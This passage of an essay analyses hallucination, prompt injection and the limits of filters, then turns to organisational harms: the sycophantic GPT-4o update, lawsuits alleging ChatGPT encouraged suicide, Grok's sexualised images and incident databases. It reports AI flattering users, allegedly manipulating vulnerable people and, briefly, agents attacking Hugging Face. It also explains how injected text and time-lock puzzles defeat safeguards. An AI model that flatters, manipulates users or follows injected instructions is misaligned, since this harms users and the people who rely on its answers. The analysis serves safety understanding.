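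The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. But when a hiring filter is built on a language model, the employer making the hiring decision often can't repair the model. An employer who rents such a filter can rewrite its instructions, but Karvonen and Marks found that remedy unreliable. The remedy that worked requires access to the model's activations, which only the developer has when the model is closed.

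## Weaknesses in language models: false answers and hidden instructions

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. In a prompt injection, a model reads an email, a web page or other material and wrongly treats part of it as an instruction. Critics often cite the two together as proof that language models have flaws no engineer can remove, because both seem to follow from how the models work. The evidence supports this claim much better for prompt injection than for hallucination.

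### Why training produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors to the first stage of training, which produces a base model that only continues text. They prove that a base model would write some falsehoods even if its training text contained none.

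The proof links writing statements to sorting them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. One simply counts a statement as true if its probability is above a cutoff, and as false if it isn't. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and arrive at this inequality:

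error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each person. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their actual share of the training text.

A model can sort a statement wrongly in two ways. If it puts a falsehood above the cutoff, it gives that falsehood enough probability to write it sometimes. Putting a true statement below the cutoff also leads to falsehoods, but less directly. When δ is small, the model gives the statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The true statements among them are few, and each has a probability below the cutoff, so they can account for little of that total, and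 most of it goes to falsehoods. If V/E and δ are negligible, a model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

Training tends to keep δ small because, if the model gave the statements above the cutoff too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its training score.

The proof applies to any system that learns to match the statistics of a body of text, so it would still apply to a different architecture with the same training goal. It does not depend on models producing text one word at a time, which critics often blame for hallucination.

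### Facts that appear only once

The inequality doesn't give the number of sorting errors to expect, so for facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate it using an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. Turing's idea is to use that share, 20%, as an estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log.

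Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts repeat it, but they are likely to get the birthday wrong for someone mentioned only in an obituary. Adding more text may not help much, because it also adds new facts that appear only once.

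Other falsehoods have causes that engineers can remove. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and answer everything else with "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful. The inequality allows this because the program's δ is large, meaning that its output does not match the statistics of ordinary text. Developers can move a model in the same direction in the later stages of training.

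Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Because of this mathematical trade-off, a model may have to answer less to be wrong less often.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how the industry grades its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 50% sure scores 0.5 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, and guessing scores higher on average even at 1% confidence. So a model that declines when it should will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked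 at ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining would earn 0. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, apparently a slip.) Guessing then breaks even at exactly 75% confidence. A model that is 50% sure would average 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point by guessing, so it does better to abstain. At 80% confidence, a guess earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and is worth making.

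On this account, language models hallucinate partly because developers have an incentive not to train them to abstain, since a model that abstains looks worse in published rankings. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a developer, because companies were always free to train for abstention and accept a lower rank. The arithmetic is still right, and it implies that models should give fewer wrong answers if the main tests begin to penalize them.

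### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, all hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without web search, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

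Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partly or not at all. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* made roughly this mistake when it described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

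In the latest results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, a share called the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it gets many fewer questions right. The table converts the published figures for several models. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so only rows with the same question set are comparable.

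| Model | Question set | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | original | 54% | 88% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | original | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | revised | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | revised | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
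| Claude Fable 5.2 | revised | 79% | 57% | 12% | 9% |

The test is mainly useful for comparing how models behave near the limits of their knowledge. Its figures are not everyday error rates, because the questions are deliberately hard and most people ask easier ones of models that can search the web.

### A largely repairable fault

Of the two Google models that answered the original questions, the newer one, Gemini 4 Argon, gave slightly fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (50%, down from 54%) but far fewer wrong ones (8%, down from 40%). It mostly declined to answer where the older model had guessed. OpenAI's models improved in a different way. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, right answers rose from 39% to 63%, which left fewer questions to guess at, and the hallucination rate also fell.

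The basic design of language models doesn't seem to fix the rate of false answers, since models of the same design differ this much. The rate can also vary with a single model's settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon at high reasoning effort, and the latest results show 4% at medium effort.

But a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

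Which model is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 scores highest with 67, against 54 for Carbon and 46 for Argon. If each wrong answer instead subtracts nine points, the penalty Kalai and colleagues attach to a 90% threshold, Fable scores 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, Carbon about 16 and Argon about 29, so the order reverses. Fable might abstain more if the question stated the higher penalty. A novelist looking for ideas and a pharmacist checking a dose should probably use different models, or at least different instructions.

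In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to teach two small models to abstain. During training on questions from medical entrance exams, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount that the researchers varied. When abstaining earned 0.3, guessing had a higher expected score only above 65% confidence. One model, Qwen-3-4B, went from 32.5% wrong answers to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. It lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. The other model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Jha and colleagues tested on only about a hundred questions, so the figures are rough, but such crude training clearly sacrifices many right answers for caution. Google's result was far better, with accuracy falling four points while false answers fell more than thirty, although Argon is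 also a newer and stronger model in other ways.

Abstention probably won't remove every false answer. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%. Abstaining makes little sense on a question that a model nearly always gets right, so its occasional wrong answers still reach the user.

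The incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticized has started to change. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main ranking, and its test of legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination. The best net score on AA-Omniscience's original questions rose from 4.8 in 2025 to 44 by September 2026. Kalai and colleagues would have predicted this improvement, but nobody has shown that the new scoring caused it.

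Developers can therefore fix much of this fault, and have done so. The remaining errors depend partly on how often developers choose to have a model decline to answer, and are partly a residual risk. Hallucination can still cause harm, but for many uses developers can manage it with money and care, as carmakers manage the risk of brake failure.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection has a different cause. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that the problem may never go away. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older fault that many engineers think it resembles.

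In an SQL injection, a website's database runs text from a visitor as a command. Engineers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This works because a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing.

A language model does not separate instructions from data, since it receives both as one stream of text. Suppose a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV. If a sentence in the CV reads like an order, nothing in the model's design guarantees that the model will treat it as part of the CV rather than as an instruction. Developers can train a model to give priority to the recruiter's instruction, mark where the CV begins and ends, or add a detector for suspicious passages. David C thinks such measures help but try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

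In security engineering, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer rights can trick into misusing its own. Engineers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk and limit the damage it can do. Ordinary software should restrict what the system may do, because the text a model reads cannot override that software's rules. One simple rule is to reduce a model's rights to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but could not send out the owner's files, because the stranger has no right to do that. Organisations should also keep records that reveal an attack in progress. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

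This argument is based on how the models are designed, and it is not a proof. David C, describing current models, writes that there is "a good chance" the problem will never be completely fixed. Someone may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Until then, the argument is hard to dismiss because it explains why each new defence has only made attacks less likely to succeed.

The history of SQL injection also bears on the pace of deployment. The attack became public in the 1990s, but by the time its use peaked, around 2010, databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites were protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears the same will happen with language models, which companies are now building into most kinds of software. Website owners could at least fix SQL injection late, which may not be possible with the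 weakness in language models.

### How far defences have come

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test the company reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Comparing the two models indicates whether the risk is rising or falling on Anthropic's own tests, but a customer who wants to connect the model to a payment system needs to know how large the risk is against attackers who have studied the defences.

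A defence's high success rate can mislead, because attackers can try again. If a defence stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting through at least once. If the developer cuts the defence's failure rate to a tenth, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts is back at 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the calculation also leaves out that monitoring can catch someone who keeps trying and that attackers learn from their failures.

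This is why the limit on what a system may do matters more than the attacks' success rate. A 63% rate may be tolerable if the worst result is a bad summary, but 10% is far too high if an attack can empty a bank account.

### A theorem about filters

One popular defence is a filter, a separate program that inspects what goes into a model or comes out of it and blocks anything dangerous. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters have a limit in principle. Its main theorem rests on four assumptions and covers filters on what goes in, whether the harmful request comes from a user or from somebody else's text.

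- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise one could use the filter in place of the model.
- The people who build the filter can try out requests on the model but can't see inside it.
- Innocent requests vary a great deal, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that a computer can set quickly but can solve only through a long series of steps, which adding more computers does not shorten.

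In a standard puzzle of this kind, the solver must find the remainder when a number, squared t times in a row, is divided by a very large number n. Anyone who knows the two primes that multiply to n can take a shortcut. Cryptographers generally assume that everyone else has to do all t squarings, but nobody has proved it.

Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of harmful requests to it that no filter of this kind can tell from innocent ones. The model has enough time to solve a puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter cannot detect what the puzzle hides. Ball and colleagues also proved that in some settings, where it is hard to judge whether an answer will do harm, a filter on the model's output will fail even if it runs for longer than the model.

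The theorem shows only that "there is a model" for which filtering fails, so it rules out a filter that works for every possible model. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof, and they concede that it may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show whether the models people use are like that one, how often anyone would find such requests, or what share of ordinary attacks a filter stops. Similarly, computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running, but programmers still find most endless loops.

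Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that look artificial tend to turn up in practice. In 2016, somebody used a weakness that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. That is a good reason not to trust a filter completely, but one example doesn't show how often theoretical flaws are exploited.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, report measurements that fit a modest reading of the theorem. They put several kinds of filter around a range of current models and gave the filters increasing computing time. Each time, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. That level means little, because they identified harmful output mainly by keywords, which miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. The level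 may even reflect the keyword method more than the models.

Filters can also block too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of the most serious kind of workaround for its safeguards, but acknowledges that they will continue to block some harmless requests. A company can usually make a filter stricter if it accepts that more customers will be frustrated.

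The theorem does not rule out safeguards inside the model, but if the model is closed, only its developer can build them, as with the hiring filters.

### Do falling error rates refute the structural claim?

Many technologists reply that models keep improving, so critics have mistaken a temporary weakness for a permanent one. People who called a past failure of AI incurable have often been proved wrong within a year or two. Models' trouble counting the letters in a word is one small example.

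A falling rate alone cannot settle the matter, because it can fall for years towards a floor above zero. For hallucination, however, Kalai and colleagues also explain which part of the problem comes from training on text and how models can avoid it by declining to answer. The Google models show a large reduction of the kind this explanation allows. Language models need not go on producing false answers at anything like the rates of 2025, though a model that answers a wide range of questions will sometimes be wrong, as reference books and doctors are.

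The reply is much weaker for prompt injection. David C argues that defences, even if they improve, can't provide the guarantee that engineers have against SQL injection, and a lower success rate on a fixed set of tests doesn't contradict that. Halving the rate of hallucination also roughly halves the harm from the same number of questions, because false answers aren't aimed at the people they would hurt most. But attackers choose their targets and concentrate on whatever still works, so halving the success rate of known attacks may reduce the harm by much less.

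Restrictions on what a system may do are effective, but they aren't a technical fix in the sense premise 2 requires, because they change how the system is used. An assistant that may read email but not act on it is safer than the one its owner wanted, but less useful. With current designs, premise 2 holds for agents that read material from strangers and have broad powers to act, but not for a model that only drafts text for a person to check. If a model could reliably separate instructions from data, the technologists would be right about agents as well.

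Total harm can also rise as models improve. If the rate of false answers falls by three-quarters while people ask five times as many questions, the number of false answers rises by a quarter. People may also check answers less often as errors become rarer. This supports critics who care about total harm, although the number of correct answers would rise by even more.

The two weaknesses call for different limits on deployment. An organisation can measure how often a model hallucinates on the organisation's own questions, judge how much harm a wrong answer would do, and expand use as the error rate falls. With prompt injection, it first has to limit what the system can do, because having resisted past attacks is weak evidence that the system will resist the next one. The welfare agency could let a model draft decisions on benefit claims for staff to check long before letting it read claimants'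 emails and change their records unsupervised.

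## Harms that come from incentives and organisations

An AI system can do harm when the model behaves much as its maker trained it to, or when the maker knows of a fix and doesn't apply it. Unlike hallucination and prompt injection, which begin as faults in the model, these harms come from what the company rewards, tests and decides. Better engineering helps only if the company has a reason to use it.

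### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

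OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people probably used the flattering version in those few days.

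OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

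Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The model then learns to flatter, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer two points higher.

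OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI had stated in its written guidelines that the model should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

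Restoring the old version fixed what the update had broken, but no change to the model could fix the business decision to trust the update's popularity over the testers' doubts. OpenAI promised to change how it makes such decisions by testing for sycophancy and blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users liked the new version. Releasing the update more slowly would not have helped much by itself, because the A/B test was already a small release and it measured how much people liked the model, which flattery increases.

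### Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm

Families and former users have since sued OpenAI over much graver harm. In a case filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23 (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve such cases, in which the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In another suit, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).

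The litigation was still growing in late 2026. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits and said it expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that over three months of philosophical conversations ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are recovering, say that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic.

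These are one side's allegations, and even if all of them are accurate, they can't show how ChatGPT affects suicide overall. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, so one would expect some 45,000 deaths a year among 500 million users if the chatbot had no effect. Fifteen or so lawsuits don't establish whether the true number is higher or lower, and some people may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a friend. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by just 1%, it would cause 450 more deaths a year, and nobody would notice them in the total. A transcript can still prove that a chatbot gave one vulnerable person terrible advice, which is a defect whatever the overall effect.

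Developers can reduce this harm by training a model to recognise signs of suicidal thinking, refuse to discuss methods and direct the person to help. OpenAI was already testing answers to questions about suicide before the flattering update, though most of the tests that could stop a launch concerned malicious users. The effects of such training can wear off during a long conversation, and distressed people may talk to a chatbot for hours.

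Other safeguards change who uses the product and how. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. That November, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and which had faced the first lawsuits of this kind, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. The company gave up part of its business by doing so, a decision an engineer probably could not have made alone.

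Habib's father also asked a question about business: "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" Helping with homework, one purpose a company could give, does not require discussing the meaning of life with a child for three months. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. OpenAI's account of the April update gives this claim limited support. It shows that user approval once influenced training in a harmful way, but OpenAI describes this as a mistake and withdrew the update within days.

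### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot built into X, Elon Musk's social network. In December 2025 its developer, xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), gave all users tools for generating and editing images. People soon discovered that Grok would digitally undress real women and girls in photographs. Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that users made millions of sexualised images of people who had not consented, and that Musk's companies took weeks to bring this under control. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, alleging that abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs.

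The company first responded by limiting the image tools to paying users. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026, in which the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's companies of harming consumers by leaving out safeguards. Virginia says that restricting the tools to paying users did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable". It also accuses X of misleading the public in January about changes meant to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, because users could still make such pictures through a separate app and website.

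Virginia argues that most major AI developers had already built their products to refuse such requests. If so, xAI could have prevented much of the harm by adopting a technical fix that existed before the launch. The state alleges in its complaint that the weak safeguards were a deliberate strategy to attract users because Grok was behind its competitors.

The lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so they do not independently confirm those reports. Their best evidence comes from xAI itself. Its published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that a person is underage. xAI had also marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. Dupré reports that Musk at first laughed at the altered images and praised X's user growth while they kept appearing in large numbers. His reaction doesn't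 establish why xAI had chosen its safeguards months earlier.

The company calls the episode misuse. It told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to abuse the tool (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*), and it has sued several users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, pointed out that in the first such suit, against a man in South Carolina, xAI was blaming a user while other plaintiffs blamed xAI. Both claims can be right, because some people will get round any filter, but a developer that installs a weak one makes it much easier for them.

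Better filters would also have solved only part of the problem, because refusing new requests does not remove pictures already online. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the platform still carried explicit material. Someone has to find that material and take it down, and a company has to pay for the work.

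### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers in older industries have long known that a system can fail even when every part works. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are dangerous because they have parts that interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, small events that are harmless on their own will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

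*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart, such as harmful and harmless requests; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kroll and colleagues argue that no such score can establish that a system is safe, because safety also depends on the staff, procedures, deadlines and incentives around the model.

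They draw six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts add up to a safe whole, and they push responsibility down to whoever operates the machine. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, discouraged bad news. When a test by its risk staff showed how vulnerable it was to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed it.

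The flattering update fits the lesson that parts which are safe separately can cause harm together. OpenAI had tested the new reward signal, the memory feature and the fresher data separately, and each looked like an improvement. The flattery apparently came from combining them. A procedure that approves changes one at a time can miss this kind of problem, however carefully people follow it.

Kroll and colleagues illustrate the habit of pushing responsibility downwards by returning to the case of the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. People are bad at this because they lose concentration when they have nothing to do. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Kroll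 and colleagues write that the car failed to recognise the victim, but they don't mention that Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake, which would have made the example stronger.

Safety researchers disagree about the remedy. Perrow doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one further complicates the system, and he thought society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Others have studied organisations with excellent records in dangerous work and concluded that constant attention to small irregularities can keep even unreliable equipment safe. Kroll and colleagues follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks added controls are worthwhile if designers derive them from a model of the whole system, including managers and regulators, but that removing a hazard is better. For Grok, removing the hazard might have meant not offering to edit photographs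 of real people.

Studying only disasters can't show how much haste raises the risk of one. Investigators nearly always find rushed work and ignored warnings after a catastrophe, but they would probably find the same in many companies that never had one. Measuring the effect of haste would require comparing hasty companies with careful ones. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the absence of accidents does not prove a system safe. Their lessons are a good guide to where to look for danger, but a regulator can't use them to judge how much danger there is.

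### What incident reports record

Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined a much wider range of cases in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. CSET had earlier analysed over 200 of these incidents in detail, tracing how the system's behaviour led to the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns in those incidents. Because CSET had not chosen them at random, Hoffmann then checked whether the patterns also fitted a random sample of 200.

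| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures |
| Misuse | Someone uses an ordinary system to do harm | Forum users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attack | Someone manipulates or breaks into the system | Prompts that evade ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | Software in Arkansas that miscalculated disabled people's home care |
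| Failure of human oversight | The person checking the system misses its errors | Staff who accepted false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad effects where people use it | Starbucks shift schedules that changed at short notice |

AI failure was the most common mechanism, linked to 89 of the 200 incidents. Technologists and critics can both find support in that figure. Better engineering might have prevented many of those 89 harms, but Hoffmann did not identify an AI failure in the other 111 incidents, and making those systems more accurate would not obviously have helped.

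The cheating case shows how human oversight can fail even when the procedure requires it. Immigrants to Britain had to pass an English test, and the testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sent someone else to sit it. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and called all the others questionable. The government cancelled thousands of visas. Anyone who looked at the total would have realised something was badly wrong, but the procedure apparently required staff to judge only one recording at a time.

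In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved or what its developer intended. In the dispute over Grok, Virginia describes something close to harm by design, while the company describes misuse. Internal documents might settle this question better than the images can.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of the harmful systems did only one job, such as scheduling shifts or scoring defendants. This is a useful warning against rules that cover only the most powerful models. However, Hoffmann relies on examples and did not calculate a correlation, which would require knowing how capable each system was and how many people used it. The conclusion also covers only past harms. The link between capability and harm may well become stronger, since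 the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used abilities that the shift-scheduling software of the 2010s did not have.

The database has other limits, most of which Hoffmann points out. It depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, so it probably has too many entries about deepfakes and too few about badly designed work schedules. Slow harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, hardly appear. One entry may describe a single injury or a practice that affected thousands of people, and the Grok episode could count as one incident despite its millions of images.

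A more serious problem is that nobody divides the number of incidents by the amount of use, so the figures can't show whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous. If incidents rise by half while use doubles, the rate per use falls by a quarter. The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, while use was also growing very quickly. Hoffmann writes that the surge suggests current efforts at prevention may be falling short. That is possible, but journalists may also have become more interested in AI, which would raise the count by itself. The incidents are still evidence that certain kinds of harm happen, and of how they happen.

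### Judging a system where people use it

Integration harm is particularly hard to detect by testing a model in a laboratory. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. According to the evaluation Hoffmann cites, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and they were less likely to make an arrest. Testing the microphones would not have revealed this harm, because it came from sending a limited number of officers to more places.

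The main argument for assessing an AI system in its setting is that safeguards on the model can leave other causes of harm in place. Assessors usually start with a model, identify the dangerous things it can do and add safeguards against them. The alternative is to start with the harm and work backwards through everyone who contributes to it. For comparison, after Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system around New Orleans. The city needed stronger levees, but they could not fix the weak public services and crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to the deaths.

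The method identifies many places besides the model to act against fake sexual images. Companies that compile training data can remove abusive pictures, which helps every developer who uses the data. Payment firms can refuse to serve sites that sell such images, search engines can remove the images from results, and websites can take them down when a victim complains. In 2024 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises of this kind from several companies. Charities that work with victims can help decide what counts as abuse, a question on which software engineers have no special expertise. These measures might have limited how far the images spread, but they would not have excused xAI from installing a better filter.

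The approach has drawbacks. A developer that improves a model improves every product built on it, while an assessment of one hospital's use is little help in judging the next hospital's. Thousands of schools and small firms can't each hire a team of experts, so they would need shared guidance and outside help. Some dangers also come more from the model than from the setting. For example, once a developer has published the weights of a model that writes effective malware, there is no particular place of use to inspect.

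### Changing incentives without slowing down

If a harm comes from incentives, one can try to change the incentives without changing the pace of deployment. Kroll and colleagues describe how technology companies changed their own incentives in this way. Large internet services rarely crash, partly because of site reliability engineering, a discipline whose central tool is the error budget. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will accept, say 0.1% of the time, or 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Programmers may launch new features until failures use up the budget, and then launches wait until the service is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but this is deliberately difficult, and staff must write up what happened.

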